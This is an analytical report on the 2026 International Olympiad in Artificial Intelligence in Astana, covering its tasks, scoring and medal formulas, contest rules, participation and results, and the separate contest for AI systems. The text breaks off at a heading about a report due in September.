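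Most of the readily available accounts of the week come from sources with a reason to praise it. Astana Hub was a partner, and the Belarusian ministry was celebrating medals. DKNews.kz relied largely on statements by Mussin and the minister for AI. Even The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026), published during the week, used photographs from the Akorda, the president's office. These accounts are reliable enough on who attended and spoke, but they are poor evidence of whether the network worked, the food was good or the buses ran on time. Astana Hub and DKNews.kz reported no technical faults or complaints, but they would have had little reason to report any.

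Accounts by team leaders and contestants would be more useful, especially from teams that won nothing. So would a technical report by someone who worked on the contest and was free to describe what went wrong.

The informatics olympiad publishes records of this kind. Its minutes (IOI, 2025) include decisions its committee made by email between meetings, down to a ruling on whether one immigrant student could compete. Its technical committee reports separately on each contest. *International Technical Committee Report* (Mareš, 2025) describes "an exceptionally high number of technical issues" in 2025, although their impact on contestants was minor. Visitors who watched only the ceremonies could easily have missed these faults and the work that contained them.

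## The contest tasks and how they were scored

The two medal rounds took place in Astana on 4 and 6 August, and IOAI scheduled each from 09:00 to 15:00. Students worked on three practice tasks at home in July, but these did not count towards the medals.

The Times of Central Asia reported that the first round developed themes from the practice tasks and the second had three new problems. It also reported that teams had a month for the home tasks, whereas IOAI's June slides scheduled the home round for 1 to 15 July. Both may be right, because teams could keep studying the tasks after the deadline for answers.

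The home round probably helped well-organised teams most. A student with a good trainer could arrive knowing which methods had worked or failed on the home tasks, and much of that would still be useful on 4 August. But announcing the themes early also helped students whose teachers had never covered them. The second round depended less on preparation in July.

The first round must also have had three problems, because AI systems attempted the students' tasks in a separate contest whose rules set three problems per day (IOAI, 2026). That left students an average of two hours per problem.

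IOAI's *Call For Tasks*, which invites researchers to propose problems for 2027, lists what the Scientific Committee looks for. One criterion is "hammer resistance", meaning that no general-purpose method should solve the task without adaptation. A complete solution should need several insights, with partial credit for some of them. The program should also run in under ten minutes on a T4, a modest graphics processor (GPU) from 2018. At ten minutes a run, a contestant can fit only twelve consecutive runs into two hours and has to choose carefully which changes to test.

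### What contestants had to know

IOAI (2025) published the 2026 syllabus about ten months before the olympiad. The syllabus has four parts: programming and classical machine learning, neural networks, computer vision, and language and audio. Any topic not listed is excluded. For each topic, the syllabus specifies whether contestants need the theory, the practice or both. For example, they must understand how gradient descent works because it is the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. For many newer methods, they only need to know when and how to use them.

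Of these newer methods, Whisper turns speech into text, and Qwen-Audio and Voxtral can answer questions about a recording. The vision part includes diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can then produce a new picture from pure noise. It also includes multimodal models such as CLIP, which represents pictures and captions as lists of numbers, with a picture's numbers close to those of the captions that fit it. The syllabus lists all of these under practice and does not mark which topics were new in 2026. Only one of the ten vision topics, the convolutional layer, requires theory.

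That emphasis suits a contest in which students write programs, and it makes a very wide syllabus manageable for teenagers. It also lets someone do well with a diffusion model without being able to explain the mathematics behind it. The committee may want to change the balance, since its call for 2027 asks for more theoretical tasks, including some for pen and paper.

### From notebook to leaderboard

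Contestants worked in the programming language Python, mostly in Jupyter notebooks. A notebook is a document that divides code into short pieces, which the user can run separately, and shows each result below its code. This is convenient in machine learning because loading data or training a model can take minutes, and the user can change other code without repeating those steps.

IOAI's *Contest Rules* for 2026 cover the same three contests as in 2025: the Individual Contest, the Team Challenge and GAITE. The detailed rules below are the ones IOAI (2025) issued for Beijing, and the rules for Astana may have differed on some points.

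In Beijing, each task normally came with a baseline, a simple working program that performed poorly. The contestant improved on it and submitted code, a trained model or a set of predictions, depending on the task. A grading system ran the submission on validation data and returned a provisional score during the contest. The final score came from separate test data that contestants never saw.

The second set is necessary because testing on new data removes the advantage that a contestant could gain by luck from submitting many versions of a model. Suppose the validation data consist of 1,000 photographs and a contestant submits 50 versions, each of which is really right 85 per cent of the time. Their measured accuracy would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. If the versions made independent mistakes, the best of the 50 would appear to be right about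 87.5 per cent of the time, although it was no better than the others. Versions of one model usually share many mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller.

The AI systems in Astana were limited to 50 submissions per problem. IOAI promised them a submission environment "analogous" to that of the main contest, and the June slides on the students' technical rules have a heading for evaluation limits. Students therefore probably had a limit too, though it may have been different.

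In Beijing, contestants could see their own provisional scores, the baseline's score and the best score so far, but not their rank or who had the best score. People outside the hall could follow the full provisional leaderboard live.

### Twenty Questions with 1,400 animals

One of the 2026 home tasks was a version of the game Twenty Questions. The contestant's program had to identify which of about 1,400 animals was hidden by asking at most 15 yes-or-no questions.

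An ideal question divides the remaining animals in half, leaving 700 after the first question and 350 after the second. Getting from 1,400 animals to one takes about 10.5 halvings (the base-2 logarithm of 1,400), so a perfect player would sometimes need ten questions and sometimes eleven. The limit of fifteen questions looks generous, because fifteen yes-or-no answers can form 32,768 different sequences, about 23 for every animal.

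Real questions rarely divide the animals so evenly. Information theory measures the value of an answer in bits, and the answer to a perfect halving question is worth one bit. If the answer is yes for a share *p* of the remaining animals, the average value is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

The following table shows how many questions a player would need on average if every question split the animals in the same proportion.

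| Share of animals with the answer "yes" | Bits per question | Questions needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 10.5 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 11.9 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 14.5 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 22.3 |

If each question fit one animal in five, the average player would use almost the whole allowance. An unlucky player would fail, because fifteen "no" answers would still leave about 49 animals.

Questions can also overlap. "Does it have feathers?" is useful at the start but useless once the player knows the animal is a bird. Towards the end, the program may have to tell apart two species of gecko, and most ordinary questions have the same answer for both.

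Wrong answers would do even more damage. A language model answering the questions might be mistaken about an obscure animal, and some questions, such as whether an animal is large, have no clear answer. If one answer in ten were wrong at random, each answer would provide at most 0.53 bits of information. Fifteen answers would then provide at most about eight bits, enough to distinguish only about 250 animals. A program that eliminated an animal after one contradictory answer would often discard the right one. It would do better to give each animal a probability and adjust it after each answer.

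A sensible program would estimate how evenly each possible question would divide the remaining animals, then ask the one that would divide them most evenly. Students who had prepared from the syllabus would recognise this method, because a decision tree, one of the classical models listed there, splits data in much the same way.

In another home task, students had to train a model to guide a delivery robot to a package and then to the right destination while avoiding obstacles. The usual method for such problems is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, but the 2026 syllabus does not list it. Students could have stayed within the syllabus by using an ordinary search program to find good routes and training a network to imitate those routes.

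### A 2025 task: hints for a language model

In *Concepts*, a guessing game from the first round in Beijing in 2025, the contestant's program supplies the hints and a language model on the judging server guesses, according to *An IOAI solution repository* (2025), a collection of write-ups of past tasks. The problem is a reasonable example of what contestants faced in Astana, because IOAI's *AI Model Track* describes the 2026 problems as similar to those of 2025.

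The program gets a target word, the list of words from which the guesser may choose, and a list of permitted hints such as "Box", "Weapon", "Society" and "Fire". It has to output four sequences of at most ten hints each. The guesser reads the hints and returns its ten best guesses. The score depends on whether the guesser picks the target and, if so, how confidently.

If the target is "volcano" and the guesser's list also contains "oven" and "dragon", "fire" is a poor hint because it suits all three. The program needs hints that fit the target much better than they fit the other words, just as a good question in the animal game separates the remaining candidates.

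A program cannot try every combination. If there were 100 permitted hints, there would be about 17 trillion ways to choose ten, even ignoring order. A common shortcut is to choose the best single hint, then the hint that adds most to it, and so on up to ten, which would take only 955 trials. This shortcut can miss hints that work well only as a pair, so a stronger program might keep several promising sequences at each step.

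Contestants could use pretrained language models with fewer than a billion parameters, such as Facebook's OPT-125M, to predict how the guesser would respond to the hints in each trial. A small model will not always associate the same words as the guesser, so a sequence that works on the contestant's own model may fail on the server. Hints that work on several different small models would be safer.

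The first approach in the repository's write-up, credited to Australia and Brazil, is worth about 16 points out of 100. So even a solution from a national team's contestant could earn only a small part of the marks, and the task left plenty of room to separate good contestants from the best.

### Turning results into points

Accuracy on one task and a guesser's confidence on another are not comparable, so the jury has to convert results to a common scale before adding them. In Beijing, IOAI used this formula for each submission:

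points = 100 × (result − baseline) ÷ (maximum − baseline)

The maximum was the best contestant's result or 90 per cent of the result of the Scientific Committee's solution, whichever was higher. In the rules' example, the baseline is right 60 per cent of the time, the committee's solution 95 per cent and the best contestant 90 per cent. Ninety per cent of the committee's result is 85.5 per cent, so the best contestant's result sets the maximum. A contestant who reaches 85 per cent has covered 25 of the 30 percentage points between baseline and maximum and receives 83.33 points.

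The same program would earn a different score against different contestants. If another contestant had reached 95 per cent, the program would earn only 71.43 points. If nobody had done better than 85 per cent, the committee's solution would set the maximum and the program would earn 98.04. Scores are therefore relative to each year's contestants, and a total from Astana cannot be compared with one from Beijing.

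The formula's advantage is that a task on which accuracies range from 50 to 60 per cent can count as much as one on which they range from 20 to 90. Including the committee's solution also helps prevent inflated scores when everyone does badly. If the best contestant in the example had reached only 65 per cent, that small improvement on the baseline would be worth 100 points without the committee's result, but about 20 with it.

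This protection disappears when the baseline is good. Suppose the baseline were right 90 per cent of the time and the committee's solution 98 per cent. Ninety per cent of the committee's result would be 88.2, which is below the baseline, so the best contestant's result would set the maximum, however small its improvement over the baseline. If that contestant reached 91 per cent, another at 90.5 would get only 50 points, and on 1,000 test examples the difference between them would be five answers. The committee can avoid this by choosing tasks with weak baselines, and there is no sign in the rules that the problem arose in Beijing. But the fairness of a total still depends partly on how carefully the committee picks its baselines and measures.

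Each task was worth at most 100 points, and the jury added up the task scores from both rounds. If the Astana contest kept this scale, the highest possible total for its six problems was 600.

In Beijing, only a team leader could appeal against a result. The jury could ask the leader for more information or a meeting, and it did not accept repeated appeals on the same issue. An accepted appeal could raise or lower a score.

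### How many contestants win a medal

Science olympiads commonly give medals to about half of the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in the ratio 1:2:3. IOAI's 2025 rules follow this pattern, with at least one-twelfth of contestants receiving gold, at least a quarter receiving gold or silver, and at least half receiving a medal. The jury sets each cut-off at the highest score that meets these minimums, so contestants who tie at a cut-off all get the better medal.

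One-twelfth of a field of 450 is 37.5, which rounds to 38 gold medals. The table gives the medal counts for 450 and two other field sizes, assuming no ties at the cut-offs.

| Contestants | Gold | Silver | Bronze | All medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 37 | 73 | 110 | 220 |
| 450 | 38 | 75 | 112 | 225 |
| 466 | 39 | 78 | 116 | 233 |

Blake (2026), in *Pavel Durov Puts $116K Into IOAI 2026*, reports 466 contestants in Astana and 220 trophies from the founder of the messaging service Telegram, one for each medallist. Under the 2025 rule, which gave medals to at least half of contestants, 466 contestants should have produced at least 233 medals. The most likely explanation is that the 466 included GAITE students, who cannot win medals. Under the same rule, 220 medallists would mean at most 440 contestants in the Individual Contest, leaving at least 26 others. IOAI had seven accredited GAITE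 countries at the end of June, and seven teams of four would make 28 students. The figures therefore fit the 2025 rule well, but they come from a short news item and do not prove that Astana used it.

A contestant wins a medal by finishing in the upper half of the field, not by reaching a fixed standard, so the skill needed for a bronze changes as IOAI grows. If most newcomers come from countries with little training in AI, a bronze becomes easier for students from established teams to win.

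Under the 2025 rules, contestants who missed a medal received an honourable mention if, on at least one of the two days, fewer than half of the contestants had beaten them. The three highest scorers overall received trophies.

### Rules on outside help

Machine-learning specialists usually build on free software libraries, look up documentation and adapt models that others have trained. A contest that banned all of this would test memory more than skill, but one that allowed everything would partly test who could find the best existing solution. In Beijing, IOAI set the following limits.

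| Kind of help | 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| Libraries | A fixed set, including PyTorch and scikit-learn; no TensorFlow or Keras |
| Websites | Documentation for Python and the main libraries, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and a translation site |
| Pretrained models | Those included in the installed libraries, plus any the task allows |
| Chatbots | GPT-4o-mini only, with at most 4,000 tokens per query |
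| Hardware | Identical laptops and GPUs, with at least 24 gigabytes of memory |

The fixed software matters because a program can behave differently with another version of the same library. IOAI tells anyone who wants to try the 2025 tasks to use Python 3.12.7 and the same package versions as the competition environment.

The rules on internet access were confusing. They allowed contestants to visit Hugging Face, where people normally download models, but also specified that contestants' machines had no internet connection and could not download any. The site was probably allowed for its documentation. Contestants could not log in to any website or post questions.

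According to IOAI's *Second version of the contest rules is here*, the committee planned to offer ChatGPT 4o, which contestants could use to improve code, find mistakes and ask questions. It excluded DeepSeek R1 and more advanced models as too powerful for the olympiad's educational aims. The final rules allowed only GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and weaker than ChatGPT 4o. A token is a piece of a word, and 4,000 tokens are roughly 3,000 English words, so a contestant could paste in a task and some code but not a large project.

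This compromise is easier to defend than a complete ban. A weak assistant can correct syntax, which helps students who know the mathematics but have less practice in Python, and contestants still have to find the main idea themselves. But what counts as weak keeps changing. By August 2026, GPT-4o-mini was two years old, and small models that could run on a single GPU had improved a great deal. IOAI covered language models in a technical appendix to the 2026 rules, but it may have chosen a different model or limit.

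In Beijing, supervisors watched the contestants' screens live and recorded them. Students could not bring phones, books, calculators or data storage, but they could bring small mascots and ask to use their own keyboard or mouse. The June slides mention a proctoring app called LateranAI, which suggests that IOAI planned similar supervision for Astana.

Team leaders were a separate risk because those who translated the tasks saw them up to three hours before the students did. Under the 2025 rules, these leaders signed a confidentiality agreement and gave up their phones and laptops for the whole translation session. They could use their devices afterwards but could not discuss the tasks with anyone until the round was over. Students could use their phones until they entered the hall, so preventing leaks depended on keeping the leaders offline. In Astana, contestants were scheduled to arrive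 in the hall between 08:00 and 08:30, while their leaders were still translating.

Leaders could also help their students by slipping hints into the translations. The organisers in Beijing published all translations after the contest, which let other countries check them. A team whose leader had added hints faced a penalty. For languages that the translation site did not support, the organisers gave leaders a GPT-4 draft to correct.

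### The GAITE contest

GAITE students competed at the same time and in the same hall as everyone else. In Beijing, their first-round tasks resembled the standard ones, but they could ask for hints. Their second-round tasks were simpler, and they could again ask for hints. They had their own scoreboard.

For 2026, IOAI summarised GAITE as the IOAI competition plus hints. If that was exact, GAITE no longer had simpler second-round tasks, and its students worked on the same problems as the others on both days. That would have made GAITE harder but also better preparation for the standard contest, since students could find out how far they got with the real tasks. However, IOAI may have left out a detail for brevity.

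The scores measure different things depending on whether students lose points for taking hints. Without a deduction, every student should take all the hints, and the scores show only what students can do with help. If each hint loses them points, the scores also reflect how well students judge whether a hint is worth taking. For the 2025 contest, IOAI left the size of any deduction to be announced beforehand.

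GAITE awards have three levels, with the same cut-offs as gold, silver and bronze. With 26 students, at least 13 would receive an award, including at least three at the top level. Countries could still ask to switch between GAITE and the standard contest at the end of June, for example if their team had found the home tasks too hard or easier than expected.

### Robots in the Team Challenge

The Team Challenge changes every year. In Burgas in 2024, teams used AI tools to make an album cover and a music video for a Bulgarian pop star. In Beijing it was a robotics contest called Future Factory, IOAI wrote. In Astana, teams programmed Galbot's robots in four stages:

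1. From 10 July, all teams prepared at home.
2. On 3 August, they competed in a five-hour simulation round, in which their programs controlled virtual robots.
3. From 4 to 6 August, the ten best teams adapted their programs to real robots.
4. On 7 August, these ten teams competed in a three-hour final at Alem.ai.

Because the robots were simulated, more than a hundred teams could compete on one afternoon without a physical robot for each, and a program that drove its robot into a wall caused no damage.

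The schedule was demanding for the ten finalists. IOAI planned to announce them between 17:00 and 19:00 on 4 August, and the second medal round took up most of 6 August. The finalists must therefore have had most of their time with the robots on 5 August and in the evenings, when other contestants could rest. The finalist teams probably included many candidates for individual medals, so reaching the final may have slightly hurt their individual results.

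A program that works in simulation can fail on a real robot because the simulation is always simpler than the world. Suppose a robot has to drive to a shelf and pick up a box. If its camera points one degree off, the robot will misjudge the position of a box one metre away by about 1.7 centimetres, which is enough to make a gripper with a centimetre to spare miss it. If the wheels slip by 2 per cent, the robot will stop ten centimetres short on a five-metre drive. Reflections, shadows and delays between a command and the movement cause further errors.

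Small chances of failure also add up over a long task. If a job has eight steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the robot completes the whole job only about 66 per cent of the time. A good program therefore checks the result after each step and retries the step if it failed.

Teams can prepare for some of this by adding imperfections to the simulation. The Japanese space agency JAXA did so in a simulator competition for robot programmers, varying the lighting and disturbing the robot with small random accelerations. A program that succeeds under many slightly different conditions is more likely to work on a real machine.

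Professional teams face the same problem. eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* describes a contest meant to test whether AI systems that do well in simulation can repeat their results on physical robots. Its finalists also had to use a real machine, at an in-person final in Vienna.

The final in Astana tested whether a team could diagnose and correct such errors in a few days. With only ten finalists and one three-hour session, luck could affect the order, for instance if a robot dropped a box it had picked up reliably during practice. Teams had half an hour to appeal after the final, compared with an hour after the simulation round. The closing ceremony began at 16:00 the same day.

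## Who took part and who won

The best estimate is that 466 students from 108 countries and territories competed in Astana. Hetq's Armenian news report *Armenian High Schoolers Win Two Broze at AI Olympiad* gives both numbers, and Blake's item on the Telegram trophies also reports 466 students. Other published figures range from "over 400" to "more than 500" students and from 103 to 110 countries.

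Two of the other student counts come close. AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team has been...* (2026), a release by an industry group that helps to train the Russian team, gives 465 students from 105 countries. TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Turkey's state research council, gives 473 from 108. The Alliance's 465 probably includes the eight Russians, because it reported growth of 64 per cent, which from Beijing's 284 contestants makes about 466 in total. It also wrote that the Russians competed against 465 students, and adding eight to that gives 473, but the match with TÜBİTAK's count is probably a coincidence. TÜBİTAK may have included a few students who registered but did not compete.

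Astana.kz (2026), the city's website, and The Times of Central Asia gave a less exact figure of more than 500 students. DKNews.kz reported about 500 participants, mentors and jury members together. That total is too low, because 466 students and at least one adult for each of the 108 delegations make at least 574 people without the jury. The 500 is most likely the number of students, rounded up.

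Most of the country counts seem to come from registration lists. IOAI had 103 countries and territories when registration closed and 106 on 30 June. Polskie Radio used 103, while the city and DKNews.kz used 106. Astana Hub gave 110 during the olympiad, which may include delegations that cancelled. TÜBİTAK published its figure of 108 two weeks after the event, when the organisers would have known who had come.

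### How much the olympiad grew

The medal counts help explain why growth figures differ. According to AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int'l AI Olympiad debut* (2026), the jury awarded 37 gold, 73 silver and 110 bronze medals. The 2025 rule gives exactly these numbers for 440 contestants, so the other 26 or so of the 466 were most likely GAITE students.

An unofficial table of the Beijing results on the programming website Codeforces lists 284 contestants, of whom exactly half (142) won medals. The 284 were therefore the students competing for medals, and the 16 GAITE students bring the total to 300. IOAI announced the figure of 310 before the event, and RT's *Russian teens sweep gold at global AI contest* repeated it afterwards.

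| Comparison | Beijing 2025 | Astana 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students announced for Beijing, all students in Astana | 310 | 466 | 50% |
| Medal contestants in Beijing, all students in Astana | 284 | 466 | 64% |
| Medal contestants in both | 284 | about 440 | 55% |
| All students in both | 300 | 466 | 55% |
| Countries and territories | 61 | 108 | 77% |

The Alliance's 64 per cent is too high because it counts GAITE students in Astana but not in Beijing. Both like-for-like comparisons give 55 per cent.

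IOAI counted 61 countries in *Mountains Crossed, Friendships Endure* (2025), its closing release from Beijing. In 2026 the number of countries grew faster than the number of students, so the average delegation shrank from 4.9 students to 4.3. Most of the growth must therefore have come from countries that sent one team, not from established countries sending more students.

AlphaGalileo reports that 18 countries made their debut, which is almost certainly too low. Burgas had 32 countries and territories and Beijing had 61, so for the other 90 of the 108 to have competed before, at most three could have attended both. The 18 may be the newcomers that won a medal.

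### Who could afford to come

IOAI received 43 applications for financial aid and approved 40, more than twice as many as in 2025, according to its summary of the May community meeting. If all 40 delegations came, they made up 37 per cent of the countries and territories represented in Astana.

Aid probably explains part of the growth. IOAI supported at most 19 delegations in 2025, so the number of supported delegations rose by at least 21, while the number of countries rose by 47. Some supported countries might have come anyway, and others may have cancelled despite the aid.

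The summary does not include the amounts. A supported delegation may have received anything from a small fee reduction to most of its costs, and delegations normally pay for their own flights, which for many teams would cost more than the fee. An approval rate of 93 per cent therefore shows that IOAI turned away few applicants, but not that the aid was enough. The rate also excludes countries that never applied. At least 22 of the 130 countries and territories accredited as of May did not compete, and some may have lacked the money.

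### The medals

Artem Gorokhov of Russia won the Individual Contest, ahead of Dauzhan Beketov of Kazakhstan and Shao Zixi of China. Gorokhov was in the tenth grade at a physics and mathematics school in St Petersburg. Russian schools have eleven grades, so he may be able to compete again in 2027.

According to the Alliance, the first-round problems covered audio, robots in a virtual environment and a word search based on meaning. In the second round, students wrote one program to detect text written by language models and another to generate versions of the olympiad's logo. They also carried out an adversarial attack on a vision model, making small, hidden changes to a picture so that the model would misread it.

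Russia won seven gold medals and one bronze. Its eight students made up less than 2 per cent of the medal contestants but won 19 per cent of the golds. China came second and Poland third, according to the Alliance and Polskie Radio.

The results that are easy to find come from national organisers and the press, not from an IOAI results table. The table below compares some of them with the unofficial Beijing table. Iran's results come from PressTV's *Iran wins four medals at 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

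| Country | 2026: gold, silver, bronze | 2025: gold, silver, bronze |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7, 0, 1 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Poland | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Kazakhstan | 2, 2, 4 | 3, 1, 3 |
| Iran | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 2 |
| Turkey | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 1 |
| Armenia | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

If the ranking puts gold first, China's team of eight must have won at least five golds to finish ahead of Poland, which won four golds and four silvers, and no more than Russia's seven. Russia, China and Poland therefore won at least 16 of the 37 golds. Iran won medals, so its team must have reached Astana and competed, which had depended on Kazakhstan's government admitting it.

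In the Team Challenge, New Zealand won the Best Demonstration Award for the best performance in the robotics competition, DKNews.kz reported. Hong Kong won an award for creative robot design, and Brazil won one for its use of AI in robotics. DKNews.kz described the teams as international but listed the awards by country, so the teams were most likely national.

New Zealand's result shows how easily the olympiad's different awards can be confused. Two of its four students came from Pinehurst School, which announced the result as *World Champions at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The title presumably refers to the robotics award, as New Zealand was not among the top three countries in the Individual Contest.

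It is unclear who won the GAITE awards because national media mostly covered medals. The GAITE results would show how far students from countries new to olympiads got with the tasks.

### Kazakhstan's eight medallists

All eight Kazakh students won medals (two gold, two silver and four bronze), according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* (2026). An average team of eight would win four medals, fewer than one of them gold. Russia and Poland matched the 100 per cent medal rate that DKNews.kz emphasised, and won more golds.

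Four of the eight had already competed in Beijing. Allowing for different spellings, their names are on Astana Hub's list of the 2025 medallists.

| Student | School | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dauzhan Beketov | Lyceum No. 165, Almaty | Bronze | Gold |
| Sultanbi Isatai | Nazarbayev Intellectual School, Karaganda | Gold | Gold |
| Abu Kanabek | Republican Physics and Mathematics School, Almaty | Gold | Silver |
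| Alem Amenov | Bilim-Innovation Lyceum, Semey | Not on team | Silver |
| Zhanibek Kassymkhan | Nazarbayev Intellectual School, Taldykorgan | Gold | Bronze |
| Ulugbek Usmanov | Nazarbayev Intellectual School, Taraz | Not on team | Bronze |
| Islamnur Khusainov | Nazarbayev Intellectual School, Taraz | Not on team | Bronze |
| Dinmukhammed Yntykbay | Nazarbayev Intellectual School, Taraz | Not on team | Bronze |

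Beketov improved most, rising from a bronze medal to second place in the world, and became the first Kazakh student to finish in the top three. Both gold medallists had competed in Beijing, but two of the three 2025 gold medallists won a lesser medal at home. None of the eight students attended a school in Astana.

### Why more medals meant a lower rank

Kazakhstan won one more medal than in Beijing but fell from joint fourth to sixth in the unofficial country rankings. It won one more silver and one more bronze but one fewer gold, and these rankings normally compare golds first, using silvers and bronzes only to break ties.

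The larger field does not seem necessary to explain the drop. Two golds, two silvers and four bronzes would also have put Kazakhstan sixth in Beijing, behind Russia, Poland, India, Vietnam and Singapore.

The larger field raised the number of medals on offer from 142 to 220. Kazakhstan's share of all medals fell from 4.9 to 3.6 per cent, and its share of golds from 12.5 to 5.4 per cent. It would have needed four or five golds to keep its share of them. With so many new countries, though, a bronze may have been easier to win than in Beijing.

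Kazakhstan won more medals than in 2025 but fewer golds. The 2025 and 2026 teams are level at 14 points if a gold is worth three points, a silver two and a bronze one. Beketov's second place is the clearest improvement, though it does not appear in a medal table.

### What medal tables leave out

IOAI awards medals to individuals, and other people compile the country rankings from them. The Codeforces table for Beijing lists Japan's two teams separately, one in joint eighth place and the other in joint 31st, though together they won five medals.

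Team size also affects medal counts. In Beijing, some countries had eight contestants and others four, while the Isle of Man and Venezuela had one each. A country with two teams has twice as many chances to win medals, although its second four students are usually weaker than its first. If Iran sent four students to Astana, as it had to Beijing, all of them won medals and they averaged two points on the same scale, slightly better than the 1.75 averaged by Kazakhstan's eight. Kazakhstan won twice as many medals as Iran.

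With so few students, one student's result can also change a country's rank. If Isatai had narrowly missed gold and won silver, Kazakhstan would have had one gold instead of two and probably a lower rank, though the team's ability would have been almost the same.

Kazakhstan won eight medals, but its results do not show whether competing at home helped or hurt the team, which did better than in Beijing by one measure and worse by another. The students had no long international flight and knew the local food and language, which could have helped them in two six-hour rounds. They also competed in front of their own officials and press, which could have made them more nervous.

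Results from earlier hosts do not show clearly whether hosting helps a team. China won no gold at home in 2025 and finished 11th, then came second in Astana with at least five golds. If anything, that suggests a disadvantage, but China may have chosen or trained its team better the second time. Bulgaria won one gold and two bronzes as host in 2024, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Wins One Gold, Two Bronze Medals in 1st International AI Olympiad*, and three bronzes in Beijing, but the two results are not comparable because the 2024 medals went to teams.

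Three hosts in three years, with different formats and students, are far too few to measure a host effect. A fair test would compare many countries' results as host with their results in the years before and after, and adjust for the size of the field. Russia's record is better evidence of lasting strength because Russia came first in both Beijing and Astana, and the field in Astana was much larger.

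### The handover to Singapore

Safin (2026) reported in *Singapore to Host International AI Olympiad in 2027* that Kazakhstan's representatives handed the IOAI flag to Singapore's delegation at the closing ceremony. Receiving the flag does not guarantee that a country will host, since the United Arab Emirates received it in Beijing a year earlier and Kazakhstan hosted the 2026 olympiad instead.

Safin and NTU Singapore both said the choice of Singapore was announced at the ceremony, but IOAI had already published the dates, 4 to 10 July 2027, after its community meeting in May. This gave Singapore more than 13 months' notice of its dates, compared with Kazakhstan's 19 weeks. IOAI's website lists the country's ministries of education and of digital development as supporters.

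The Singapore olympiad starts about eleven months after the one in Astana, so national organisers have a month less than usual to select and train their teams.

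## The separate contest for AI systems

In 2026, IOAI launched a separate contest for AI systems called IOAI²: AI Models Track. AI systems could attempt the same six problems as the students while the students sat their two medal rounds in Astana. Four months after the olympiad, IOAI does not appear to have published the entrants' names, any results, rankings or awards, or the technical report it had planned for September.

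The contest was meant to test whether an AI system can do a contestant's whole job alone. The system has to read a machine-learning problem, write a program, train a model, look at the score and decide what to try next. This is harder than answering a single question because the system must keep working for hours and recover from its own mistakes.

IOAI defined an AI system as a model together with the software around it. That software includes the harness, which lets the model write and run code, and any setup for dividing work among several copies of the model. Scores would therefore apply to the whole system, so two companies using the same model could get different results.

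### How a system competed

Under the rules, each of the two six-hour sessions had these steps:

1. When the student round starts, IOAI releases its three problems to the entrants on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests.
2. A person at the organisation starts the system with a short prompt that IOAI supplies.
3. The system works on the organisation's own computers and submits its programs to Kaggle itself, up to 50 times per problem.
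4. Kaggle runs every program on the same kind of machine, with one GPU, and scores it.
5. Within 30 minutes of the end, the system submits a short report on each problem, which IOAI later makes public.

People could watch the system's output and restart a service that had failed. If the system stopped on its own, for example by wrongly treating its work as finished after an hour, they could enter a second standard prompt telling it to continue. They could not correct its code or offer advice. IOAI said it set these limits to measure how models behave over long runs.

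The limit of 50 submissions was generous. IOAI wanted each program to run in under 30 minutes, and only twelve half-hour runs fit into a six-hour session if they run one after another. A system would have to submit a program every 2.4 minutes to use all 150 submissions in a session. The limit would therefore matter mainly for quick programs, or if Kaggle ran several at once.

Organisations had to declare what help each system used, such as internet access, search tools, private software or prompts people had written in advance. Systems could use the internet if the organisation declared it, whereas the students in Beijing could open only a few approved websites. An AI system could therefore look up a recent method during the session, which is normal in professional work but makes comparison with the students less fair.

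### Who could enter, and at what price

Each organisation could enter up to three systems, of which at most one could use a model closed to the public. The first entry was free, and sponsors of the olympiad also got a second one free. Each further entry cost 25,000 euros, about twelve times the middle price for a country's first student team.

IOAI did not explain why it charged a fee or let sponsors enter free. The fee probably discouraged organisations from entering many versions of one model, and free entry was a benefit IOAI could offer sponsors. Nobody had to travel, so a laboratory that already had a suitable system had few other costs except computing. IOAI did not pay for that, and six hours of work by a large group of AI agents can be expensive.

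Each organisation could enter up to three systems, but one company or university could count as several organisations. At a company with more than 500 employees, IOAI counted every business unit under its own vice-president separately, and gave the departments of Google DeepMind as an example. A company with ten such units could enter 30 systems, ten of them free even if it was not a sponsor. At universities, each professor's laboratory counted separately.

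Google also owns Kaggle and was one of the olympiad's global partners. If a Google department entered, another part of the same company would run the scoring. Nothing suggests that this caused a problem, and a common platform gives every program the same test. But this overlap is a good reason to release the data and let outsiders repeat the scoring.

### The June rules and the later web page

IOAI changed several conditions between its June rules and the web page it was using in late July.

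| Condition | June rules | Later web page |
|---|---|---|
| Registration closes | 15 July | 27 July |
| Who may win an award | Open-weight and publicly accessible models only | Verified entries listed under the organisation's name |
| Award | Certificate | Official IOAI medal |
| Main evidence for the jury | Results it can reproduce, plus disclosed information | Confidential records of both sessions |
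| Pseudonyms | Not mentioned | Allowed, but without a medal |

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. In June, IOAI excluded private models from awards because the jury could not reproduce their results, though it would still have ranked them for reference. A later page invited organisations to test unreleased models and did not repeat the exclusion.

The later deadline almost certainly applied, because IOAI was still advertising it in the last days of registration. The later terms on verification and pseudonyms probably applied too, since they were the detailed instructions available to entrants.

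The rules on awards are less clear. IOAI had reserved the right to update the rules before the event, but promised that updates would not "substantially alter the competition format or core participation principles". Opening the medals to private models arguably goes beyond that limit. The new procedure may explain the change, because a jury can inspect a private system's record without running the system. But the later page also referred readers to the official rules, so a laboratory with an unreleased model could not be sure whether it could win anything. A list of medallists would be needed to settle the question.

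### A report due in September

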